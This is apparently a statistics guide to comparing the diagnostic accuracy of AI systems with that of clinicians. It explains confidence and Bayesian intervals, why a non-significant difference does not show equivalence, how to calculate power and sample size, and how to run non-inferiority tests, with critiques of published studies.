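A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible accuracy was before the study, and updates it with the data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. For one score, the result is a beta distribution whose two parameters are the number of correct answers plus 1 and the number of incorrect answers plus 1. For 51 correct and 9 incorrect, the parameters are 52 and 10, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 74% to 92%. For 20 out of 20, the lower limit is about 84%.

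These numbers are almost the same as the Wilson interval's, but they have a different meaning. If we accept the prior, there is a 95% probability that the AI system's accuracy is between 74% and 92%. A confidence interval does not support that statement, although people often read it that way.

The same approach gives the probability that the AI system is more accurate than the clinician. If we treat the two sides' results as unpaired, with a uniform prior for each side's accuracy, that probability is about 91%. For paired data, a uniform prior on the share of discordant items favouring the AI system gives 99% for the 6-to-0 split and 91% for the 13-to-7 split. Many readers will find these probabilities easier to use than a p-value. However, they include leads too small to matter, so a claim that the two sides match still requires comparing the difference with a margin.

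The prior is an assumption, and it can affect the result considerably when there are few questions. Uniform priors for the two sides together imply a 25% chance that the AI system and the clinician differ by more than 50 points, and only a 10% chance that they are within 5 points of each other. Someone who knew the field might expect a much smaller gap. If their prior for the gap were a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the unpaired data would give a 78% probability that the AI system is more accurate, and the best estimate of its lead would be about 3 points, compared with 91% and 10 points under the uniform priors. With 600 questions and the same percentages, both priors would give a probability above 99.9%.

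Bowyer and colleagues tested what happens when the uniform prior is wrong, for example because all the systems are good. The Bayesian intervals for a single score were too wide on small sets, but the problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. No prior corrects for a biased choice of questions, and the simple Bayesian intervals used here also assume that the questions are unrelated.

For paired data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that also estimates the correlation between the two sides' answers. In their simulations, every non-Bayesian method had poor coverage on small sets. They designed the Bayesian method for comparing two language models, and its prior gives an 81% chance that the correlation is positive. That prior may be less suitable for comparing an AI system with a clinician, because they may find different questions hard.

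Arawjo disagrees with this recommendation. He found that the Bonett–Price interval, which Bowyer and colleagues had not tested, did better in the worst cases. Its lowest coverage in any scenario was 91.7%, against 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and it gave false alarms 1.2% of the time, against 2.3%. He also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. This may be because the method draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and fewer candidates fit well as the number of questions grows.

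However, the evidence doesn't clearly favour Bonett and Price's method for a typical small study. Both methods' false-alarm rates are well below 5%, and the Bayesian method detected true differences slightly more often (24% of the time against 20%). On the real benchmark results, their coverage differed by about one percentage point at most. Arawjo recommends a Bayesian method for paired ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, but otherwise prefers conventional intervals, partly because priors can be hard to specify and many readers expect a confidence interval. For 60 right-or-wrong questions, either method is reasonable if the researchers choose it before seeing the data. The Bonett–Price interval has the advantage that anyone with the discordant counts and the number of questions can check it by hand.

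## What does a non-significant difference show?

A non-significant difference shows that the results are compatible with equal accuracy. They are also compatible with every other difference inside the confidence interval, and with 60 questions some of those differences are large. If the AI system and the clinician in the running example answered separate sets of questions, the p-value is 0.17 and the interval runs from about 4 percentage points in the clinician's favour to 24 in the AI system's favour. The p-value measures how well a difference of zero fits the data only because researchers usually test zero.

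They could test any other difference in the same way. For example, to test a true lead of 20 points for the AI system, they would subtract the observed lead of 10 points from 20 and divide the result by the standard error of 7.2 points. The table gives the p-values for several possible leads.

| True lead of the AI system | P-value |
|---|---|
| −5 points | 0.04 |
| 0 points | 0.17 |
| 5 points | 0.49 |
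| 10 points | 1.00 |
| 15 points | 0.49 |
| 20 points | 0.17 |
| 25 points | 0.04 |

A true lead of 20 points fits the data as well as no lead, and every value in between fits better. If a p-value of 0.17 were a reason to accept that AI and clinicians are equally accurate, it would be just as good a reason to accept a 20-point lead. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) explain in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* that a high p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, since many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well or better.

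Even a p-value of 1, the largest possible, doesn't show that the AI and the clinicians are equally accurate. Suppose each answered 48 of 60 questions correctly. The p-value is 1, but Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −14 to +14 percentage points. If each had answered 4,800 of 6,000 correctly, the p-value would still be 1, but the interval would run only from −1.4 to +1.4 points. Only the larger study would be good evidence that their accuracy is close.

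### Absence of evidence

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to find evidence of one. They cite a review of 71 trials with p-values above 0.1 from a leading medical journal. Only 30% of the trials had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting a 50% difference in the treatments' effectiveness.

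Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins, octreotide and sclerotherapy. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. The trial therefore had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile really existed. A test with a threshold of 0.05 also gives a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference, so the trial was about as likely to come out non-significant whether or not that difference existed. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

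Counting non-significant studies can make the mistake worse. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but together the trials showed a highly significant 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland say the lack of significance in most of the trials long delayed recognition of streptokinase's value.

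The same could happen in a review of studies comparing AI with clinicians. If five studies used different questions and each got the scores in the running example, each would have a p-value of 0.17. A reviewer who counted significant results would report none. But the combined counts would be 255 correct out of 300 for the AI system and 225 out of 300 for the clinicians, with a p-value of 0.002.

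### "Comparable to non-specialist doctors"

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies of AI diagnosis published between June 2018 and June 2024. Seventeen of them also tested physicians. Most of the 83 studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the results don't describe current systems. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that a newer system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

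The AI models' overall accuracy was 52.1%. Takita and colleagues estimated the physicians' lead with a statistical model that adjusted for specialty, type of task and other differences between the studies.

| Physicians | Lead over AI | 95% interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9 points | −2.3 to 22.0 | 0.10 |
| Non-experts (trainees and residents) | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 | 0.93 |
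| Experts | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 | 0.007 |

The first row shows a non-significant difference of almost 10 points, and most of its interval favours the physicians. A true physician lead of 20 points would fit the data about as well as no lead.

In the second row, the estimate is close to zero, but the interval is 30 points wide. If the AI models' accuracy is 52%, that interval is compatible with non-expert accuracy anywhere from about 38% to 68%. Equal accuracy is therefore one of many possibilities, and some of the others would matter a great deal to patients.

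Takita and colleagues accurately report in the abstract that they found no significant difference between AI and non-experts. In the discussion, they call the AI models' performance "comparable", "similar" and "nearly equivalent" to that of non-experts, and on this basis they suggest using AI where medical resources are limited and in training junior doctors. The interval is too wide to support those descriptions.

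Osaka Metropolitan University's press release, *Generative AI's diagnostic capabilities comparable to non-specialist doctors* (2025), makes the claim its headline, quotes the lead researcher as saying that the research "shows" this, and gives no interval. Asian Scientist's headline, *AI's Diagnostic Skills Are Now Comparable To Non-Expert Physicians* (2025), adds the word "now", a year after the period the review covered. Both articles also report the specialists' 15.8-point lead, so a reader would probably conclude that AI had matched non-specialists but not specialists. The evidence for that ranking is weaker than it looks, because the intervals for both comparisons include a 10-point lead for physicians.

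The review's comparisons of individual models with experts need the same caution. GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than experts, while GPT-4o and Perplexity were not significantly different from them. But GPT-4 appeared in 54 of the 83 studies, and the other two appeared in only two each. GPT-4o may well have been better than GPT-4, but its non-significant difference from experts is weak evidence for that, because with so few studies a real difference can easily be non-significant.

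Takita and colleagues also relied on a non-significant result when they concluded that the risk of bias did not substantially affect their findings. They rated 63 of the 83 studies as having a high risk of bias, often because the test set was small. When they repeated the comparison with physicians using only the low-risk studies, the difference was again non-significant (p = 0.069). But two p-values above 0.05 don't show that two estimates are close. The p-value fell from 0.10 even though the second analysis used only about a quarter of the studies, which may mean that the estimated gap was larger.

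### Smaller studies that found AI "comparable"

*Artificial intelligence chatbot vs pathology faculty and residents* (Luo, Lyle and colleagues, 2024) used only five questions from a hospital conference on genitourinary cancers. Two faculty pathologists, three residents and a January 2023 version of ChatGPT answered them. Two specialists scored each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. The faculty averaged 4.75 and the chatbot 4.10. Residents averaged 2.87 without preparation and 3.50 after a short period of research.

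The difference between the faculty and the chatbot had a p-value of 0.30, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the chatbot's answers were "comparable in accuracy and clinical relevance to pathology faculty". But the article's key points describe chatbots as "not as effective as pathology faculty".

The paper's other p-values show why "not significantly different" can't mean "equal". The chatbot did not differ significantly from the faculty, or from the residents who had done some research (p = 0.33). If it were equal to both groups, the two groups would have to be equal to each other. But the faculty scored significantly higher than those residents (p = 0.01).

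Luo and colleagues published every score, so the faculty and the chatbot can be compared question by question. The faculty's average was higher on all five questions, by between 0.25 and 1 point. A test that only counts which side did better on each question could never reach significance here, because even when one side does better on all five, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. A paired t-test also uses the size of each difference, but assumes that the differences follow a bell curve. It gives a faculty lead of 0.65 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.1. With so few questions this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the faculty's answers really were better.

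Describing results as "comparable" can also obscure a possible lead for AI. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Dermatological Diagnosis*, Yamamura, Fujii and colleagues (2025) gave 30 published cases to 11 dermatologists and three models that are now out of date. Two of the models diagnosed 70% of the cases correctly and the third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 80%, while the dermatologists averaged 65.4%. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.448), and the researchers described the models' performance as comparable to the dermatologists'.

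The article's test ranked the total scores of the three models against those of the 11 dermatologists, so it used only 14 numbers and ignored which cases each side got right. The article also gives the results for each case. For each of the 30 cases, we can subtract the share of dermatologists who were right from the share of models that were right, then average the differences. This puts the models 8.5 percentage points ahead, with a 95% interval from 5 points behind to 22 points ahead. The interval accounts only for the choice of cases. It would be wider if it also accounted for the choice of dermatologists, because their scores ranged from 43% to 90%.

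For Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, the same calculation gives a lead of 15 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 30 points. This isn't good evidence that it was better than the dermatologists, because picking the best of three models after seeing the scores exaggerates its lead. But Yamamura and colleagues' data probably can't establish that the two were about equally accurate either.

### One result on both sides of the threshold

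The comparison by Prem and colleagues shows how little can separate a significant result from a non-significant one. On the 90 shared questions from the MedEvalArena test, the physicians got 77 right and the combined LLMs got 85, with a p-value of 0.08 from the exact McNemar test. Those totals and that p-value fit only one split of the discordant questions, in which the LLMs alone got 12 right and the physicians alone got 4. The table gives p-values recalculated from these counts.

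| Test | P-value |
|---|---|
| McNemar's test, exact version | 0.077 |
| McNemar's test, mid-p version | 0.049 |
| Pearson's chi-square test, ignoring the pairing | 0.047 |
| Chi-square test with Yates's correction, ignoring the pairing | 0.082 |

Two of these results are significant at 0.05 and two are not, although all four come from the same answers. The chi-square tests are the wrong choice for paired data, but either version of McNemar's test would have been defensible. A reporter might have written that AI had beaten doctors if Prem and colleagues had used the mid-p version, or that AI had matched them if they had used the exact version.

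The Bonett–Price interval for the LLMs' lead runs from −0.2 to 17.6 percentage points, whichever test the researchers choose. It suggests that the LLMs were probably more accurate on questions of this kind, but 90 questions are too few to estimate the lead precisely. Wasserstein and Lazar similarly write that a p-value near 0.05 is by itself only weak evidence against the null hypothesis.

Prem and colleagues avoided both headlines and presented the physicians' results mainly as a guide to how hard the questions were. They also compared the six LLMs with each other on all 300 questions. Scores ranged from 85.7% to 91.7% (p = 0.07), and they state that "nonsignificance did not establish equivalence".

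Another reason not to treat this result as a match between AI and individual doctors is that the physicians scored 73.3% on the 30 questions that one of them answered alone, compared with 91.7% on the 60 that two or more answered. The LLMs' lead over physicians working alone could therefore be larger than nine points, although 30 questions are too few to measure it well.

### The opposite misreading

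Readers can also mistake a non-significant result for proof that AI gives no benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

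The group with GPT-4 scored an estimated 2 percentage points higher (95% interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher, p = 0.60). The researchers had planned the trial to have at least an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, and the interval just includes a gain of that size.

The results for the final diagnosis were even less certain. The odds of at least a partially correct diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0. If physicians without GPT-4 got half of the diagnoses at least partially right, that interval would put physicians with it between 47% and 80%. The trial doesn't show that GPT-4 helped with the final diagnosis, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit.

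Goh and colleagues write in the abstract that access to an LLM "did not significantly improve" clinical reasoning. They write in the conclusion that it "did not improve" physician performance, and suggest in the discussion that access alone "will not improve overall physician diagnostic reasoning in practice". Dropping "significantly" turns a description of the trial's result into a claim about whether GPT-4 helps physicians.

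The trade press made the stronger claim in headlines such as ConsultantLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn’t Improve Physician Accuracy* and ASCP's *Physicians Using Language Learning Models As Diagnostic Aid Do Not Improve Clinical Reasoning* (2024), a digest from a professional society for pathologists. Both headlines leave out "significantly", which appears in the text below them.

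Goh and colleagues described a secondary result more carefully, in terms that would also have suited the main result. Physicians with GPT-4 spent an estimated 82 seconds less on each case, with an interval from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more. The researchers write that their data "did not confirm any differences" in time and that much larger studies would be needed to find out.

Some of the same researchers ran a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, in which 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and testing. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), an account from one of the hospitals involved, reports that physicians with access to an LLM did better on several of the tasks. This shows the risk of reading the first trial as proof that GPT-4 could not help physicians, though it doesn't overturn the first result, because the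 tasks were different.

A gain of 15 points would still be hard to reconcile with the first trial's interval, which ends at 8, at least for similar physicians and cases and the same version of GPT-4. A hospital that would pay for the tool only if it raised scores by 15 points could reasonably treat the trial as evidence against buying it.

Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, part of an organisation that reviews medical evidence, explains that a large body of evidence with no detectable difference can justify the conclusion that, practically speaking, a treatment "does not work", meaning that any remaining effect would be trivially small. That conclusion requires a narrow confidence interval and a decision about what counts as trivial. In a non-inferiority or equivalence study, researchers make that decision in advance by setting a margin.

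### How to report a non-significant difference

Taken literally, "no significant difference" correctly describes a result whose p-value is above the threshold. Reporting results this way is useful because a threshold fixed in advance makes it harder for researchers to announce a winner whenever the side they favour scores a few points higher. Wasserstein and Lazar criticise reliance on thresholds, but they accept that practical decisions often have to be yes or no. They object to basing those decisions on the p-value alone.

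Many readers take the phrase to mean "no difference", like the psychology students in the review by Lytsy and colleagues. Researchers can prevent much of this confusion by giving the estimate and its interval in the same sentence or the next. "The study did not detect a difference" is also safer than "there was no difference", because it makes clear that the study may have missed one.

| Result | Misleading wording | More accurate wording |
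|---|---|---|
| Running example, separate questions | The AI system and the clinician performed similarly. | The AI system scored 10 points higher, but its true lead could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 24 points. |
| Takita and colleagues, non-experts | AI is comparable to non-expert physicians. | The estimated difference was close to zero, but either side could be ahead by about 15 points. |
| Luo and colleagues, faculty | The chatbot was comparable to the faculty. | The chatbot scored lower than the faculty, on too few questions to measure the gap well. |
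| Goh and colleagues, main score | GPT-4 did not improve diagnostic reasoning. | The trial did not detect an improvement. Its estimate was a gain of 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. |

Some researchers may use "comparable" to mean only that two scores were close. In Takita and colleagues' comparison with non-experts, the estimated difference was small, but the interval also includes larger differences. In Luo and colleagues' comparison with faculty, it is doubtful that even the estimate was small enough to call the scores close. Writing "The scores were 0.6 points apart", followed by the interval, would avoid the ambiguity.

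The interval should also appear in the abstract, because many readers stop there. In their abstract, Takita and colleagues give only p-values for their comparisons with physicians, and neither Osaka Metropolitan University nor Asian Scientist reported an interval. Goh and colleagues included theirs in the abstract, and ConsultantLive repeated it but misprinted "−4 to 8" as "−4 to −8".

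## How many questions does it take to detect a difference?

Suppose an AI system's underlying accuracy is 85% and a clinician's is 75%. If each answers a separate set of questions, researchers need about 248 questions per side for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 60 per side, that chance, called the study's power, is only about 28%, so roughly seven in ten such studies would miss the 10-point difference. If both sides answer the same questions, fewer than 100 may be enough, but sharing questions may hardly help if the two sides' errors are unrelated.

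### Separate questions for each side

Cohen's h makes the calculation short, because its standard error is about √(2/n) at any accuracy, where n is the number of questions per side. The formula follows in three steps:

1. A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed h is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
2. The observed h varies around the true h. If the true h were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would fall short, so power would be 50%.
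3. To raise power to 80%, the true h has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. That makes 2.80 standard errors in total.

Setting h equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n per side = 2 × (2.80 / h)².

Detecting a difference between 85% and 75% accuracy (h = 0.252) with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level takes 248 questions per side. With 60 per side, the standard error of h is 0.183, so the true difference is only 1.38 standard errors from zero. Significance requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which a study of this size would find about 28% of the time.

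For 90% power, 3.24 replaces 2.80 and each side needs 332 questions. Fisher's exact test is conservative, so it needs about 270 per side for 80% power. Smaller gaps require many more questions, because halving h quadruples n. Detecting a difference between 85% and 80% takes about 900 questions per side.

Researchers often know how many questions they can get and want to know how large a difference in accuracy they could detect. The table shows how low or high one side's accuracy must be for 80% power when the other's is 80%.

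| Questions per side | Detectable if the other side is worse | Detectable if the other side is better |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 43% or lower | 99.5% or higher |
| 60 | 57% or lower | 96% or higher |
| 100 | 62% or lower | 93% or higher |
| 300 | 70% or lower | 88% or higher |
| 1,000 | 75% or lower | 85% or higher |

With 25 questions per side, an AI system would have to be almost perfect for the study to have a good chance of showing that it was better than a clinician who scores 80%. Even this estimate is slightly optimistic, because the arcsine approximation is poor near 100%. A direct calculation for Pearson's chi-square test gives about 72% power for the same comparison.

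### The same questions for both sides

For paired data, the number of questions depends on the difference in accuracy, d, and on the share of discordant items, D. A common formula for 80% power at the 5% level is

n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²))² / d².

Zarathu publishes code for the calculation, which it credits to a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor. According to the documentation for the statistical software SAS, Connor's approximation slightly overestimates the sample size needed, while an older one by Miettinen can underestimate it.

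For a true lead of 10 points, the formula gives:

| Discordant items | Only AI system correct | Only clinician correct | Questions needed | Power with 60 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | About 76 | 70% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | About 155 | 41% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | About 233 | 29% |

For a given difference in accuracy, the number of questions needed is roughly proportional to the share that are discordant, meaning that only the clinician or only the AI system answers correctly. Each discordant question that favours the clinician cancels one that favours the AI system, so more disagreement adds noise without changing the difference.

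The formula agrees with two published sample sizes to within one patient. *Diagnostic and therapeutic yield of a patient-controlled portable EEG device*, a protocol for comparing two ways of recording brain activity in the same patients, gives a sample size of 468 for detecting a 5-point difference with 15% discordant results, and 433 for a 6-point difference with 20% discordant results.

The number of questions needed also depends on the test. Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact version of McNemar's test had considerably less power than the mid-p version, which needed at most about three more pairs than the ordinary large-sample test. For the 60 questions in the first row of the table, a direct calculation gives 73% power for the mid-p version but only 56% for the exact version. Researchers who intend to use the exact test therefore need more questions than the formula gives.

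### Estimating the discordant share

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses the two expected accuracies to set limits on the discordant share in a paired study. The share cannot be lower than the difference between the accuracies, and the upper limit is the share expected if the two sides' errors are unrelated. For accuracies of 85% and 75%, the limits are 10% and 32.5%, so detecting the 10-point lead takes between 76 and about 253 questions. The upper figure is close to the 248 for separate sets because pairing gains nothing when errors are unrelated. The discordant share can exceed the upper limit only if the two sides tend to miss different questions.

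A pilot study can narrow the range further, although a small one leaves much uncertainty. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, compared four LLMs on the diagnoses of intensive care patients. In a pilot with 30 patients, Qiyuan, a model specialised for critical care, and GPT-5.1 had discordant results on 11, or 37%. The 95% Wilson interval for that share is 22% to 54%. If the true share is in that range, detecting a 10-point difference at the 5% level takes about 170 to 425 cases.

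Zheng and colleagues also took the size of the difference from the pilot, which is riskier because a pilot with 30 cases can easily show a gap twice as large as the true one. They planned for an 18-point lead for Qiyuan and calculated that they needed 156 cases. But the discordant cases split 7 to 4, which is a lead of three cases in 30, or 10 points. Detecting a 10-point lead would take about 440 cases at the stricter significance threshold they used for multiple comparisons. A pilot is useful for estimating how often the two sides disagree, but the planned difference should be the smallest one that would matter to patients or clinicians.

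An earlier study can supply the discordant share if its questions were about as hard. Prem and colleagues took a share of 30% from a comparison in which physicians averaged 66% and an LLM 52%. They stated that their 90 questions could detect a gap of 14 to 15 points, but the formula gives about 16. Their own questions were much easier, with scores of 85.6% and 94.4%. If errors were unrelated, those scores would make 18% of questions discordant, which matches the actual share. With that share, 90 questions could detect a gap of about 12 points.

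If no suitable pilot or earlier study exists, researchers can start with a cautious guess and update it partway through. Someone outside the research team counts the discordant items without revealing which side is ahead, and the team uses that count to recalculate the number of questions. This prevents the team from stopping early because its preferred side is winning. Researchers can also use the software described in *evalci* to simulate power under different assumptions about how many items are hard or easy for both sides.

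### Can repeated runs replace questions?

Averaging repeated runs can lower the detectable difference without adding questions, and Miller gives a version of the paired formula that includes the number of runs. In one example, two models answer questions whose difficulty is spread evenly across the whole range. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap would take 969 questions, but this is an arithmetic error. The formula gives about 730 with the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes between the models' scores. Miller uses the higher figure to conclude that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

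Miller also considers a test with 198 questions. With the slip corrected, running each model ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable gap from about 13 percentage points to about 7. In a comparison with a clinician, repeating only the AI system's answers would lower it to about 10.

### An 80% power claim with 12 cases

A study of two tropical diseases shows why power statements need checking. In *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy*, da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues (2026) tested four LLMs in 2024 on 12 real cases of Chagas disease and 12 of visceral leishmaniasis. Each model received each case twice, once told to act as a male specialist and once as a female specialist. The researchers counted how often the correct disease was among the model's five suggestions. No clinicians answered the cases, but comparing AI with clinicians poses the same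 statistical problem.

The female prompt did better in six of the eight comparisons and equally well in the other two. The largest gap was two cases out of 12, or 17 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers state in the limitations section that 12 cases gave about 80% power to detect an h of 0.6 or more.

The formula for separate groups instead gives a power of about 31% to detect an h of 0.6 with 12 cases per group. The standard error of h is √(2/12) = 0.41, so 0.6 is 1.47 standard errors from zero. Reaching 80% power would take 44 cases per group.

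That formula ignores the pairing, but accounting for it doesn't make the claim correct if the outcome is simply whether the disease appeared in the list. In the exact McNemar test, five discordant cases that all favour the same prompt give a p-value of 0.06. Significance therefore requires at least six, which with 12 cases is a gap of 50 percentage points. An h of 0.6 is a much smaller gap at most levels of accuracy, such as the difference between 58% and 85%. The researchers instead used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can also take account of the disease's position in the list. That test's power can't be calculated from h alone, because h describes only proportions.

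The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out small effects, but larger ones were also possible. For a 17-point gap, the Bonett–Price interval would run from 13 points in favour of the male prompt to 41 points in favour of the female one, even if both discordant cases favoured the female prompt. This interval is too wide to support their advice that the persona's gender "need not be a primary concern" when writing prompts.

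The researchers recommend 50 to 100 paired cases per disease for future studies. If 20% of cases were discordant, a study with 50 cases could detect a difference of about 17 percentage points, and one with 100 cases could detect a difference of about 12. Such a study would have a good chance of detecting the largest gaps seen here, but not of showing that there was no effect, which the researchers also hoped it might do.

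Another common problem is a power calculation based on a generic effect size. *Performance comparison of large language models on pediatric dentistry questions* reports needing 97 questions to detect a Cohen's d of 0.5. Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and 0.5 is the conventional "medium" value. A reader can't tell from this what gap in accuracy the study could detect. "80% power to detect a difference between 90% and 80% accuracy" would be much clearer.

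### Power calculated after the study

When a difference is not significant, researchers sometimes calculate the study's power by assuming that the true difference equals the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this "observed power" adds nothing, because the p-value completely determines it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level based on the normal distribution, the relationship is:

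| P-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.17 | 28% |
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 1.00 | 5% |

The running example has a p-value of 0.17, so its observed power is 28%. Any other study with that p-value has the same observed power, whether it had 60 questions or 6,000. Calculating power from the observed 10-point lead after the study therefore adds nothing to the p-value. The same calculation is useful before the study, when it gives the chance of detecting a 10-point lead if there is one.

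In this kind of test, a non-significant result always has an observed power of about 50% or less. Observed power therefore can't support the argument, made by some researchers, that a non-significant result is evidence of equality if the power was high. Comparing studies by their observed power also leads to absurd conclusions. If the scores are 85% and 75%, observed power is 28% with 60 questions per side and 49% with 120. The larger study would then count as better evidence that the two sides are equal, even though its lower p-value (0.053 instead of 0.17) makes it stronger evidence that they differ.

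A related approach is to calculate, after the study, the power to detect a difference that would matter, and to rule out that difference if the power was high. Hoenig and Heisey show that this can contradict the confidence interval. In their example, rescaled to percentage points, the observed lead is 10 points and the interval runs from just below zero to just above 20. A true lead of 20 points is inside the interval, so it is compatible with the data, but this approach would rule it out because the study had 97% power to detect it.

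Zheng and colleagues report a power of 86.2% after their study and conclude that their sample was large enough to detect the planned difference of 18 points. The observed difference was only 4.9 points, with Qiyuan scoring 64.1% and GPT-5.1 59.2%. If the two models' results were discordant as often as in the pilot, the 95% interval for Qiyuan's lead would be about −4 to 14 points, without adjustment for multiple comparisons. This interval is more useful than the power figure because it shows that Qiyuan could still have a sizeable lead. The researchers nevertheless describe the two models' performance as comparable.

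Hoenig and Heisey found articles recommending power calculations after an experiment in 19 journals, two of which required or requested them. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) disputes that such calculations are always a mistake. It agrees that the power of a single test, based on its observed effect, is often uninformative, but defends other uses of observed effect sizes in power calculations. Hoenig and Heisey also allow a limited role for power when comparing several experiments. Neither exception helps interpret a single non-significant comparison between AI and clinicians.

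Researchers should report the observed difference with its confidence interval, along with the original sample-size calculation, including the difference they planned to detect, the discordant share they assumed and the sources of both figures. The reporting scheme in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly includes a justification of the number of questions and runs, with the smallest detectable effect. A study that aims to show that AI matches clinicians needs a different calculation based on a margin.

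### When questions and clinicians are scarce

Many researchers may not be able to get 250 questions. Experts need time to write good clinical questions, and the clinicians who answer them have patients to see. For *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a study of radiation oncology, 20 physicians agreed to take part, but only 16 submitted questions. They supplied 133, of which the study used 50. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, 30 gastroenterologists answered questionnaires with at most ten cases each. Prem and colleagues kept their physician comparison to 90 questions to limit the burden. They estimate that detecting a 3-point difference would take 4,500 physician responses, or 900 from each of their five physicians.

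A shortage of questions is a good reason for a small study in a narrow specialty or on questions from real practice, but a weaker one when suitable examination questions already exist. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* found 1,766 usable multiple-choice questions in a single textbook for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. Small samples are a common problem in the field. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies, judged the sample size inadequate in 35% of them.

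Researchers can detect smaller differences with the same clinicians by spreading them across more questions. Prem and colleagues' five physicians gave 150 initial answers, but two physicians answered each of 60 questions. If every answer had been to a different question, the study could have detected a gap of about 12 points instead of 16, assuming the same 30% discordant share. The result would then describe physicians working without a second opinion.

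A small study can still be worth doing if it aims to estimate the difference. Arawjo's software takes this approach, putting estimates and intervals ahead of significance tests. Sixty questions can be enough to show that a very large gap is unlikely, or to reveal a type of error that needs further study. They usually aren't enough to determine whether there is a 10-point difference, and researchers should say so before they start.

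Small studies are much more useful if researchers design them to be combined. Five hospitals that each wrote 50 questions would have 250 between them, about enough to detect the 10-point lead even if the AI system's and clinicians' errors were unrelated. The hospitals would need to use different questions but the same scoring rules and the same version of the AI system. They would also need to publish the result for every question, whether or not their own comparison was significant, and the analysis would have to allow for real differences between hospitals. If they kept the questions themselves private, they could test later AI systems against the same clinicians' answers.

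## How can a study show that an AI system matches clinicians?

A study can show a match if the researchers decide in advance the largest difference they could accept, called the margin, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. In the running example with separate questions, the 95% confidence interval for the AI system's lead runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. With a 10-point margin, this shows that the AI system is non-inferior to the clinician, meaning that it is not worse by more than 10 points. It does not show that the two are equivalent, because the AI system could be as much as 24 points better. The difference is also non-significant, but that alone would not have shown non-inferiority or equivalence.

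### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption of no difference, which a study with few questions can rarely reject. A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption. In the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on trials of drugs and biological products, the two hypotheses are

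- null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M,
- alternative hypothesis: C − T < M,

where C is the result for the established treatment, T is the result for the new one and M is the margin. For a question set, C is the clinicians' accuracy and T is the AI system's. The null hypothesis is now that the AI system is worse by at least the margin, and a study with too few questions will usually fail to reject it.

Equivalence also requires evidence that the AI system is not better by more than the margin. The usual method, the two one-sided tests procedure, tests each side separately. In the running example, the standard error of the difference is 7.2 points and the margin is 10:

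1. Assume that the AI system is 10 points worse. The observed lead of 10 points is then 20 points away from the assumed value, or 2.8 standard errors, and the one-sided p-value is 0.003.
2. Assume that the AI system is 10 points better. The observed lead is exactly what this predicts, so the one-sided p-value is 0.50.

The first test establishes non-inferiority. Equivalence requires both tests to succeed, so its p-value is the larger of the two, 0.50. Using two tests does not require a stricter threshold, because a lucky result in only one of them is not enough to show equivalence.

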